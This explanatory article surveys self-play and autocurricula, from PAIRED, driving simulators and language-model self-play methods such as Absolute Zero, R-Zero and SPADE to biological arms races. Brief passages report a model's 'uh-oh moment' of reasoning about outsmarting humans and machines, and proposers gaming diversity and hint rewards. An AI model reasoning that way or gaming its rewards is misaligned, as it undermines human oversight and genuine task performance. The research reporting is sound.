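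PAIRED's estimate is closer to learnability than this contrast suggests. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues let both solvers try each maze several times, then subtracted the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best one. Suppose that both solvers succeed with probability $p$, that success earns 1, and that the antagonist has two attempts. At least one of them succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^2$, so the average estimate is

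$$1-(1-p)^2-p = p(1-p).$$

When the two solvers are equally good, the estimated regret equals the learnability. The measures differ when the antagonist is better, which is when a second solver adds information beyond the success rate.

### Traffic that stays difficult

Koprulu and colleagues compared these measures on a much larger scale, using a driving simulator with traffic scenes recorded on real roads. One policy controls all the learning vehicles in a scene, so it trains through self-play. Their system scores scenes the policy has already driven instead of building new ones. It replays the high-scoring scenes more often, along with some it has not used for a while.

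With 1,000 training scenes, the policy reached a 99 per cent success rate on new scenes a billion steps earlier than with random selection, which cut training time by 77 per cent. No single measure for selecting scenes was best at every number of training scenes. With 10,000 scenes, an estimate of regret based on the highest past return was among the best. With 80,000, learnability did well, reducing the steps needed by 72 per cent. Choosing the most crowded scenes worked equally well with 80,000 scenes, but less well with fewer.

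Scenes selected by estimated regret became more crowded, while those selected by learnability came to have few vehicles. This is partly because $p$ here is the share of vehicles that reach their destination. One failure among two vehicles gives a learnability of 0.25, but one among twenty gives less than 0.05.

Koprulu and colleagues argue that self-play keeps scenes difficult. When some vehicles drive better after an update, they take different paths and get in the way of others, so a scene that the policy had nearly mastered can become difficult again. More vehicles mean more such conflicts. This is a plausible example of an autocurriculum inside a fixed set of scenes, but their main results include no control for it. Researchers could test it by replacing the other vehicles with recorded ones that always follow the same paths and checking whether scores fall faster. By the end of training,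 learnability had dropped and nearly all the vehicles reached their destinations, so the difficulty didn't last indefinitely.

### A higher ceiling or a better search?

Every builder described here chooses from a set of levels that people defined. PAIRED's builder can move walls but cannot introduce doors, and the driving system cannot add a scene to its collection. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) explains that this kind of level design adapts the parameters of an environment that someone already specified. The paper extends the choice to pairs of tasks and levels, which makes the set much larger but still fixed.

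So strictly speaking, a builder does not raise the limit set by the environment. But as in Go, a fixed set of possibilities can be too large to exhaust. Even a 10 by 10 grid of walls and floor allows about $10^{30}$ layouts. Random placement almost never produces a proper maze, and solvers trained on random walls never completed the two hardest test mazes. If a learner has stalled long before exhausting the possible levels, a better search through them can lead to new skills.

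Hide-and-seek would be a good place to test this, because randomizing the walls already raised the number of phases from four to six. A builder rewarded for regret could place the walls, boxes and ramps while the teams, rules and training methods stayed the same. If box surfing appeared after far fewer than 380 million episodes, the builder would have improved the search. A seventh phase would show that the arena allowed strategies no one had found. To add a new kind of object, the builder would need a way to describe things its designers had not listed, which is one reason researchers are interested in language models that write problems.

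## Does competitive self-play work for language models?

A language model can describe objects and rules that nobody listed in advance, so a proposer that writes problems in words or code can vary more than the positions of walls. This freedom makes answers harder to check. In hide-and-seek, the simulator always determined whether a seeker could see a hider. A maths problem that a model makes up has no answer key, so training needs another way to tell whether the solver got it right.

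Developers usually avoid the difficulty by using problems that people have written. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, by learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Later it attempts maths and programming problems, a program compares its answers with the known ones, and reinforcement learning makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. Self-play is meant to remove the need for human-written problems. It has raised benchmark scores, but in experiments that separate its parts, reliable checking and varied problems appear to contribute at least as much as competition.

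### Three kinds of contest

SPIN, which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model against its own earlier version. The earlier version answers prompts that people have already answered. The new version learns to tell the two sets of answers apart by making the human answers more probable and the earlier version's answers less probable, and then becomes the next opponent. SPIN always treats the human answer as better and never checks whether either answer is correct. The contest ends when the model's answers are indistinguishable from the human ones, so the human data limit how good the model can become.

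In SPIRAL (2025), one model plays both sides of multi-turn, text-based zero-sum games. As in backgammon, the two sides compete directly and the rules determine the winner, so the result is exact and takes little compute to check. Any benefit for maths, however, has to carry over from the games. The two roles can also be unequal. If the first player wins 60 per cent of games between equals, a win from that side is weaker evidence of good play. SPIRAL therefore measures each result against the average for the same role, as does *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

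Most recent work pairs a proposer with a solver, as Alice and Bob did. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a single model play both roles with the same weights. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes two copies of a model and trains them in turn, freezing one while the other learns. *Agent0* does the same with agents that can use software tools, and its abstract calls their relationship a "symbiotic competition". According to *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), SPICE bases its questions on passages from a large collection of documents.

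| Method | What the proposer writes | What checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | short Python programs | running the program |
| R-Zero | questions in words | a majority vote among the solver's own answers |
| SPICE | questions about documents | the document |
| SPADE | whole games or simulated software tools | code that the proposer wrote for that game |

In the proposer–solver methods whose rewards appear below, the proposer gets the most reward when the solver sometimes succeeds. These contests are therefore not strictly zero-sum, and they are less adversarial than hide-and-seek.

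### Letting Python decide

An Absolute Zero task has three parts: a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might sort a list of numbers and return the second one, so the input 7, 2, 9 gives 7. In deduction, the solver receives the program and the input and has to predict the output. In abduction, it receives the program and the output and has to find an input, and any list that gives 7 is correct. In induction, it receives several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description and has to write the program, which is then tested on further pairs that the solver has not seen.

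For the first two kinds of task, the proposer writes only the program and the input. Python runs the program on the input to get the output, so nobody, including the proposer, needs to know the answer beforehand. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice. Zhao and colleagues started training with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, they showed the proposer a few of its earlier tasks each time and told it to write something different.

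### What the proposer earns

Let $p$ be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. Absolute Zero pays the proposer

$$r = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if } 0 < p < 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

R-Zero's main reward, as *Learning What to Practice* (2026) restates it, is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

| Solver's success rate p | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
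| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both give no reward for tasks that are trivial or impossible for the solver. Among the remaining tasks, Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for those the solver almost always fails, while R-Zero gives the highest reward for those it solves about half the time.

The difference is smaller in practice, because Absolute Zero has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of attempts. A very hard task will often produce no success at all, and then it earns nothing. If the true success rate is $p$ and the solver makes $n$ attempts, the proposer's average reward is

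$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n.$$

With eight attempts, the average reward is highest when the solver succeeds about 26 per cent of the time. A task with a true success rate of 12.5 per cent earns 0.53 on average, only slightly more than one the solver gets right half the time.

A more serious difference, which the table also doesn't show, is that R-Zero has no answer key, so its $p$ is the share of attempts that agree with the solver's most common answer. This share equals the solver's true success rate only if that answer is correct. If the solver splits evenly between two wrong answers, its true success rate is zero, but R-Zero gives the proposer the full reward of 1.

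### How much the models improved

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three programming benchmarks and six maths benchmarks, which include problems from the American competitions AMC and AIME. The overall score is the mean of the programming and maths averages. Alibaba developed the Qwen models and Meta developed Llama. The "B" in model names stands for billions of parameters.

| Starting model | Before | After |
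|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The self-taught coder model scored 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable 7B model trained on human-written problems. For Llama, training on human-written maths problems worked better than self-teaching and raised its score to 20.5.

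One experiment by Zhao and colleagues helps show how much the contest contributes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B again without rewarding the proposer, so the current model still wrote the tasks but learned only from solving them. The score reached 45.4 instead of 46.8, which preserved four fifths of the gain. Other changes lowered the score more. It was 43.8 without the earlier tasks in the proposer's instructions and 43.3 with deduction tasks alone.

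The 1.4-point gap may not mean much either. Each AIME exam in the test has 30 problems, and the models answered each problem once, so solving one more raises the overall score by about 0.28 points. Solving five more would close the gap. How much the proposer contributed is therefore uncertain, but most of the improvement evidently came from practising on checkable tasks.

Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero improved Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.49 points in maths and 7.54 in general reasoning. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.81 points in general reasoning after three rounds. These gains are measured against the same model before R-Zero training, so they don't separate the effect of the proposer's reward from that of the rest of the training.

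### New reasoning or old knowledge?

Absolute Zero trained a 7B coder model only on Python tasks, yet the model gained 15.2 points in maths and only 5.0 in programming. Its pretraining data presumably included plenty of maths, so one explanation is that self-play taught it to make better use of what it had already learned, for example by working step by step and trying another approach when one failed.

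If a model solves a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts, it has an 88 per cent chance of solving it at least once in twenty attempts. If training raises the rate to 60 per cent, a benchmark that takes one answer per problem will show a large gain, even though the model could already solve the problem before training. Reinforcement learning works largely by making such successes more frequent, since it needs a successful attempt to reinforce.

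Two comparisons in the Absolute Zero results suggest that self-play may not be a strong source of new skills. The self-taught Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.4 in maths, close to the 37.0 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had trained further to follow instructions. Llama, which started with a maths score of 3.4, gained much less than the Qwen models, although one might expect the weaker model to gain the most if self-play were a strong source of new skills.

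This evidence leaves open whether self-play can teach a model new skills or only draw out old ones. A model that masters tasks it used to solve one time in ten may begin to solve others that used to be out of reach, and repeating this many times could greatly extend what it can do. Researchers could test this by giving the original model hundreds of attempts at each problem and checking whether the trained model solves any that the original never does. The problems would have to be new, so that neither model could have memorised them.

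Training also draws out some unwelcome reasoning. During its Python exercises, the Llama model wrote about wanting to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need human oversight. The reward depended only on the answer and its format, so it did not discourage this kind of reasoning.

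### When the majority is wrong

Suppose R-Zero's solver gives the same wrong answer to a question in 60 per cent of its attempts and the right one in 30 per cent. The wrong answer will usually win the vote and become the label, and training will then make it more common. The proposer's reward for this question is 0.8, higher than for most questions the solver understands well. As the solver repeats the wrong answer more often, the reward falls and the proposer moves on to other questions. The error remains, but the system treats the question as mastered because the solver's answers agree with each other.

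*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several variants of the solver disagree. This can reveal mistakes that only some variants make. But if the variants share a blind spot, they will agree on the wrong answer, much as both copies of KataGo overlooked the ring attack. Agreement among similar models is therefore a less reliable check than running the program.

### A proposer that writes whole games

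SPADE's proposer writes a complete small game in Python, with a starting position, rules for each move and a scoring function. The solver then plays it over several turns. The proposer also writes a hint. If $\bar r_h$ is the solver's average score with the hint and $\bar r$ its average without, the proposer earns more the larger the gap

$$\bar r_h - \bar r.$$

This is a version of the regret that PAIRED uses, with the solver that has the hint in place of the antagonist, so the proposer again gains nothing from impossible games. Natasha Jaques worked on both methods.

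A proposer could exploit this reward by asking the solver to guess a random number and putting the number in the hint, which would produce a large gap and teach nothing. Liu and colleagues forbid hints that give the exact answer and give the hint gap a weight of only 0.4. The other 0.6 goes to a simpler reward for games that the solver wins 40 to 60 per cent of the time without help. A guessing game with a large range would not earn this reward because the solver would rarely win.

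Three Qwen3 models each trained on 400 batches of up to 24 games. The table shows the average score of the largest model (30B) on eight benchmarks in maths, science, programming and logic puzzles.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 50.2 |
| fixed human-designed tasks | 53.0 |
| fixed games written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE without documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without a memory of past games | 53.2 |
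| SPADE without proposer training or memory | 40.5 |
| full SPADE | 58.3 |

The documents are passages from textbooks, web pages and forums, which the proposer reads before writing a game. The memory shows it earlier games with large hint gaps. A trained proposer that lacked one or the other did about as well as a fixed set of tasks, so an adapting opponent was not enough on its own. With an untrained proposer and no memory, the model did far worse than before training. GPT-5.5 was also an untrained proposer without a memory, but its games helped. This suggests that the 30B model wrote poor games until training improved them.

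These comparisons have weaknesses. Liu and colleagues used the same eight benchmarks to choose each version's best checkpoint and to report its results, which inflates all the scores. Several controls also change two things at once. About four fifths of the full method's gain comes from the four sets of logic puzzles, which most resemble the training games, while scores on the two AIME exams rose by only about one point each. For the two smaller models, the hint gap was below zero for long periods, so the hints did more harm than good. Those models still improved by more than five points, so regret can hardly explain their gains.

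A separate set of runs trained the models to use simulated software tools, such as a database they had to search and update. The 30B model gained 13.9 points on a benchmark whose tasks closely resemble the generated ones and 3.6 points on one whose tasks resemble them less.

### Forty-one mazes in a row

Without documents to read, SPADE's proposer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. By one measure of variety, it produced about 4 effectively different games per 100, compared with 68 per 100 when it had documents. Training a proposer only on its own output can reward repetition, because a game that earned a high reward once will probably do so again until the solver masters it. Liu and colleagues also describe an "invisible leash", in which a model that draws only on its own output narrows towards the patterns it already tends to produce.

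The obvious remedy is to reward variety. R-Zero compares the wording of the questions in each batch and deducts reward from those with many near-duplicates, but a proposer can avoid this penalty by rephrasing the same problem. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ivison (2026) in which proposers learned to game explicit rewards for diversity. In that work, outside documents kept the problems varied for longest.

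However, a model needs more than varied games to learn well. The SPADE model that fell to 40.5 had documents, and its games were as varied as the full method's, but they weren't at the right level, or perhaps weren't sound enough, to learn from.

Documents also bring in knowledge that the proposer lacks. When the proposer and solver are copies of one model, they know the same things, so without outside material the proposer can't set problems that go beyond what the model already knows. Even with documents, the proposer can't write a game more complicated than the model can express in code.

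### Does the checker matter more than the contest?

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals that self-improving systems learn from, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's judgement of its own work at the bottom. They conclude that systems improve more with higher-ranked signals, and that models with weak checks typically confirm their own errors and lose variety. This fits the contrast between Absolute Zero and R-Zero. But good checkers exist mainly for maths and code, so it is hard to separate the effect of the checker from that of the subject. Another limitation is that one person classified all the papers.

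Recent methods mostly try to improve the training problems or the checking of answers rather than intensify the competition. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* gives the proposer some human examples to imitate and trains the solver only on problems of medium difficulty, both human-written and generated. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role that writes code to draw images, so that models can practise answering questions about them. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge.

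*LongZero* (October 2026) extends training without human data to reasoning over long texts. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (October 2026) starts from R-Zero but argues that the solver's uncertainty is a poor guide for teaching tool use, because a question can confuse the solver even when a tool wouldn't help.

### Strategies written as code

A language model can also write the programs that compete, which requires no change to its weights. In Foundation Model Self-Play (2025), Aaron Dharna, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune had a model write programs for both sides of a game, such as a chase between two simulated cars, and revise them based on the results. The model can replace a simple rule with a search algorithm in one step, so its knowledge of algorithms can help self-play escape local optima. That knowledge also makes it harder to tell where a strategy came from, as with the Core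 War programs of Kumar and colleagues, because the strategy may have been in the model's training data.

### Hide-and-seek in fifty games

In October 2026, the company MirroS published *AgentGarten*, a report by Jiawei Chi, Shangchen Miao and colleagues on building simulated worlds for AI agents. It describes a new version of hide-and-seek played by pretrained agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agents saw the arena through computer-generated images, without the exact positions that the 2019 agents received, and acted by writing short Python programs.

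Nobody retrained the model during the experiment. After each round of five games, the hider and the seeker each reviewed what they had seen and done, and wrote lessons into their own initially empty "playbook", which they could read in later rounds. By round 4, hiders were moving panels to build shelters, and by round 10, seekers were using a ramp to get over walls. In one game, a seeker's jump from the ramp fell short, so it pushed the ramp closer and tried again.

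That is at most 20 games to the first milestone and 50 to the second, compared with about 25 million and 100 million in OpenAI's experiment. The abstract presents the difference as a large gain in learning efficiency. Later in the report, Chi and colleagues say the numbers do not give a direct ratio, and there are several reasons to agree.

Most importantly, GPT-6 Astra had been trained on text about walls, ramps and hiding places before its first game. That text very likely included accounts of the 2019 experiment, which was widely reported. GPT-6 Astra had to apply known ideas in an unfamiliar world, whereas OpenAI's agents started with random weights and had to discover that ramps were useful at all. The new count of games also leaves out pretraining.

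The contest was also simpler. One hider prepared the arena before one seeker took its turn, so neither had to coordinate with teammates or react to an opponent moving at the same time.

The milestones may not be comparable. OpenAI's figures mark when a behaviour became common over huge numbers of games. Chi and colleagues describe a single recorded run and give no win rates, so a shelter "by round 4" might be one that a hider built only once. They describe the ramp in one place as a way into shelters and elsewhere as a way over an inner wall, and climbing an inner wall would not have to be a response to anything the hider built. They also report no defence against ramps.

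It is therefore unclear whether the two players were setting each other new problems. The same procedure also worked in four other worlds that had no opponent. In one of these, two cars had to cross a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and their time fell from 71 seconds in the first round to 41 in the fourth. Writing down lessons may be all the agents needed. Repeating the hide-and-seek runs with a fixed playbook for the hider would show whether the seekers learn less when their opponent doesn't adapt.

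## How far does the comparison with biological arms races hold?

Leibo told Quanta Magazine that his group had wondered whether "the history of life itself is a self-play process". Baker was more careful about hide-and-seek, saying "We aren't doing evolution in this environment", although he saw some similar patterns. Life has kept producing new behaviour for hundreds of millions of years, which no training run has come close to doing. This record is encouraging for trained agents only if competition between living things produced it, and if agents resemble species in the respects that made competition work.

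### Running to stay in place

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that she has to run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. The American biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the Queen in 1973 to explain a pattern in the fossil record. According to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, he used the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms. Extinction rates differed between kinds of organism, but within each kind, old groups were about as likely to die out as young ones. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, writes the pattern as

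$$N(t) = N_0\,e^{-\delta t},$$

where $N_0$ is the number of groups at the start, $N(t)$ is the number left after $t$ million years and $\delta$ is the extinction rate. If $\delta$ is 0.1, half the groups are gone after about 7 million years, and half of the survivors after another 7 million.

Van Valen reasoned that lineages that have been adapting for longer are no less likely to go extinct, because other species make up much of a species' environment and they keep adapting too. When one species does better, its competitors do worse. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) points out that species can still improve under this hypothesis. Their improvement does not lower their risk of extinction, much as two hide-and-seek teams that improve at the same rate see no change in their rewards.

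Researchers soon questioned the constant extinction rate, though Solé thinks it fits some well-preserved groups. Even a constant rate would not establish the cause, because random changes in climate could also make old and young groups equally likely to die out. Under an alternative, the Court Jester model, contests between species matter most over short periods, while climate and geology matter most over long ones. Other critics object that many organisms get by without constantly adapting, and that species don't compete for a fixed quantity of resources. The hypothesis is also mainly about extinction, and a species could keep up with its rivals forever without becoming more sophisticated.

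### Life, dinner and rare enemies

*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) presents a different theory, about escalation. It describes an arms race as a runaway process in which an adaptation in one lineage favours a counter-adaptation in another, and so on. The two sides may belong to different species, like cuckoos and the birds that raise their chicks, or to the same species, like rival males. They may have the same task, as in Go, or different tasks, as in hide-and-seek.

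In their classic account of biological arms races, Dawkins and Krebs expected escalation to end in one of several ways. One side may drive the other to extinction, or reach its optimum and so keep the other from reaching its own. Both may settle into a local optimum, as flowers and bees seem to have done, or the two may cycle for ever.

It does predict that one side may have an advantage. A rabbit that loses a chase loses its life, while a fox that loses one misses only its dinner. Under this "life–dinner principle", natural selection should be stronger on rabbits, and rabbits should be ahead. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, tested the reasoning with a mathematical model. Each of $N_y$ predators makes $a$ attacks per year on a population of $N_x$ prey, and a share $p$ of the attacks succeed. Other causes kill prey at the rate $\mu_x$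 and predators at the rate $\mu_y$, and $b$ measures how readily unsuccessful predators starve. Selection is stronger on the prey only if

$$b < (ap)^2\,\frac{N_y}{N_x}\,\frac{\mu_y}{\mu_x}.$$

Suppose that $a$ is 10, $p$ is one half, and $b$, $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are all 1. With ten prey per predator, prey that lower their attackers' success rate by one percentage point live about 0.67 per cent longer. A predator that raises its own success rate by one point lives 0.33 per cent longer, so the life–dinner principle holds. With 100 prey per predator, the predator's gain is unchanged, but the prey's gain falls to 0.10 per cent because each prey rarely meets a predator. Dawkins later named this the rare-enemy principle. Prey usually outnumber their predators, often greatly, so the prey's advantage may be uncommon.

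In a second model, McLean and colleagues let both sides evolve their running speed. Both often kept getting faster while the share of successful attacks settled at a constant level. Selection on both sides was weaker when one was far ahead, because a slight gain in speed would not change the outcome. This disengagement is also a problem in competitive training. Speeds could rise indefinitely in this model only because running faster had no disadvantages.

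### Races that slow down or break off

In 2002, Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey demonstrated escalation between the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. They grew the two together for about 400 bacterial generations, then exposed bacteria from one stage to phages from earlier and later stages. The hide-and-seek experiment lacks this kind of comparison. Bacteria resisted earlier phages better than later ones. Over time, the bacteria resisted a wider range of phages, and the phages infected a wider range of bacteria. Separate cultures evolved in different directions even though they started with identical organisms.

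In 2011, Alex Hall, Buckling and colleagues reported that the escalation slowed down in the same pair of organisms. They attributed this to growing disadvantages, since a bacterium that resists many phages, or a phage that infects many bacteria, does less well in other ways. Fluctuating selection then became more important. In this process, a phage that specialises in the most common type of bacterium does well until that type becomes rare, when another type of phage gains the advantage. Solé describes a similar pattern in water fleas and a bacterium that infects them.

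In other cases, one side gets so far ahead that the race stops. Rough-skinned newts carry tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison, and the garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance to it. Charles Hanifin, Edmund Brodie Jr and Edmund Brodie III (2008) compared the newts' poison with the snakes' resistance, which they measured by how much a dose slowed a snake's crawling. In more than a third of the places they sampled, the two were so mismatched that neither species could currently drive the other's evolution, and in all of those places the snakes were ahead. Where snakes can safely eat any local newt, a slightly more poisonous newt gains no protection.

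This is the opposite of what the life–dinner principle predicts, but a snake may die if it eats a newt that is too poisonous for it, so its life is at stake too. The snakes may also be adapting to the newts more than the newts are adapting to the snakes. Michael Hague and colleagues found in 2020 that the snakes' resistance closely followed the local newts' poison, while the newts' poison depended more on how the newt populations were related to one another than on how resistant the snakes were.

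### Did rivals make primates clever?

The most ambitious biological argument for autocurricula is about human intelligence. Nicholas Humphrey proposed in 1976 that primates need their intelligence mainly to deal with one another. In Leibo and colleagues' version, clever individuals manipulate others to rise in the group's hierarchy. Selection then favours even cleverer companions, and intelligence increases until anatomy stops the brain from growing. Robin Dunbar later found that primates with a relatively large neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, tend to live in larger groups.

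Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham (2017) re-examined the link between social life and brain size with data on more than 140 primate species. They allowed for body size and common ancestry, since related species may have inherited both large brains and large groups from the same ancestor. Diet predicted brain size, but group size and other measures of social life did not. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, perhaps because fruit is harder to find or because it provides the energy a large brain needs.

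Dunbar and Susanne Shultz argued the same year that researchers should separate the causes of large brains from the constraints on them. A species might need rich food to support a large brain even if that brain evolved because of social life. This could explain why diet matters, but not why group size stopped predicting brain size in the larger study. Group size is also a crude measure of social difficulty, because living in a large herd may take less cunning than living in a small group whose members scheme against each other.

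Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner (2018) used a model instead of correlations to calculate how large brains and bodies would evolve to be if brains used energy and brought in food by solving different kinds of problem. The model produced human-sized brains and bodies when 60 per cent of the problems were ecological (an individual against nature), 30 per cent required cooperation, and 10 per cent were competition between groups. None were competition between individuals, the kind most like self-play. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions about how skill turns into food, so they are not measurements of our ancestors' lives.

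In a 2024 model by González-Forero, the brain expanded without direct selection for brain size. It grew because development linked it to ovarian follicles, which were under selection. The expansion depended on a challenging environment and apparently also on cumulative culture. This result does not rule out a role for rivalry, but human intelligence is not an established example of an autocurriculum.

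### Species and networks compared

Even well-established arms races are only a partial guide to trained agents.

| | Living species | Hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| What passes on | genes, and in some species learned behaviour | everything that training changes in the network |
| Source of variation | mutation and the mixing of genes | random actions, followed by updates that favour the successful ones |
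| Cost of a defence | energy, growth or offspring | mainly preparation time |
| Numbers | prey usually outnumber predators | one to three agents per team |
| Other parties | many species | none |
| Changes to the surroundings | may outlast the organism that made them | disappear after each game |
| The losing side | may die out | keeps training |

Two differences favour the agents. Natural selection depends on how many descendants an organism leaves, whereas the learning algorithm estimates the value of each action within a game and passes any improvement to every later agent. But a species contains many different individuals, so an old defence can survive in a few of them and spread again when it becomes useful. The hide-and-seek agents all share one network, so if training erases a skill, they all lose it. The saved opponents in a league partly make up for this.

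Because they share a network, hiders and seekers also inherit from the same source, unlike newts and snakes. Dawkins and Krebs discuss a similar complication in ants, where queens and workers have conflicting interests but share a gene pool. Sharing a network probably doesn't matter much in hide-and-seek, because the same six phases appeared when each agent had its own.

Trade-offs could matter more. In *Evolutionary Diversification of Prey and Predator Species Facilitated by Asymmetric Interactions*, Zu, Wang and Huang (2016) found five possible outcomes in a model where attack and defence involve trade-offs. A hider spends time locking boxes, but it does not have to grow or feed the network that controls it. If trade-offs of that kind slowed the phages, agents might escalate for longer than bacteria do. However, a small network may have to give up one skill to learn another, which would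 have a similar effect. Training networks of several sizes and testing them against old opponents would show whether this happens.

Because the two sides have equal numbers of agents, the rare-enemy effect, in which a species adapts little to an enemy it seldom meets, does not arise. The zero-sum reward also makes the stakes equal, whereas a rabbit that loses a chase loses its life and a fox that loses one misses only a meal. Agents trained in a league may still meet some opponents rarely, but the league's designers can make those opponents play more often, while no one adds foxes when rabbits become worse at escaping them.

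Losing agents also get more time to recover than a species would. After the hiders learned their ramp defence, the seekers took about 270 million episodes to learn box surfing. A predator that hunted badly for that many generations might well have died out. Van Valen writes in *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy* that new competitors replace the losers in nature. Hide-and-seek has no newcomers, so the arms race continues only if the losing team eventually finds an answer.

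Life's continuing novelty is poor evidence that two teams in a fixed arena would keep inventing, mainly because it may owe a great deal to interactions among many species and lasting changes to their environment. A newt that is safe from snakes still has to cope with other predators, parasites and the weather, any of which can present a new problem. Organisms also change their surroundings in ways that last. A beaver's dam creates a pond where other species live and adapt, whereas a hider's fort disappears when the game ends.

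### Relatives in the reward

Animals also differ from trained agents in how their interests overlap. Hiders on the same team share one reward completely, and hiders and seekers are pure opponents. Relatives in nature share some of their genes, so their interests overlap only in part. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, tried to build this into multi-agent learning. They gave each agent a string of artificial genes and the reward

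$$r_i^* = r_i + \sum_{j \ne i} h_{ij}\,r_j,$$

where $r_i$ is agent $i$'s own payoff and $h_{ij}$ is the share of genes it has in common with agent $j$.

The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who cooperates loses $c$ and gives the other player $b$. Selfish players do best by refusing to cooperate. Under the new reward, cooperating changes an agent's total by $hb - c$, where $h$ is the fraction of genes the two players share. Cooperating therefore raises that total when $hb > c$, a condition biologists call Hamilton's rule. In one experiment, 64 agents each had a different set of six genes, with two variants of each gene. Agents could recognise individual opponents but not see their opponents' genes. If $b$ is twice $c$, an agent should cooperate with opponents that share at least four of its six genes. The agents' behaviour matched the rule, while agents with ordinary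 rewards never cooperated.

This match is weak evidence about evolution, because the rule follows directly from the reward that Rosseau and colleagues chose. It mainly shows that the agents learned to maximise that reward. In a second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart, and they cooperated more often when they mostly met relatives.

Rosseau and colleagues expect an arms race of increasingly complex strategies in a richer world, but have not yet tested this. They plan to use a version of Neural MMO in which agents reproduce and their genes mutate. One type of agent might then be closely related to two others that are nearly unrelated to each other. It might learn to mediate between them or to side with one. A version closer to biology would leave kinship out of the reward and let it affect only whose policies get copied. If relatives still learned to help one another, they would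 have done so without a reward designed to encourage it.
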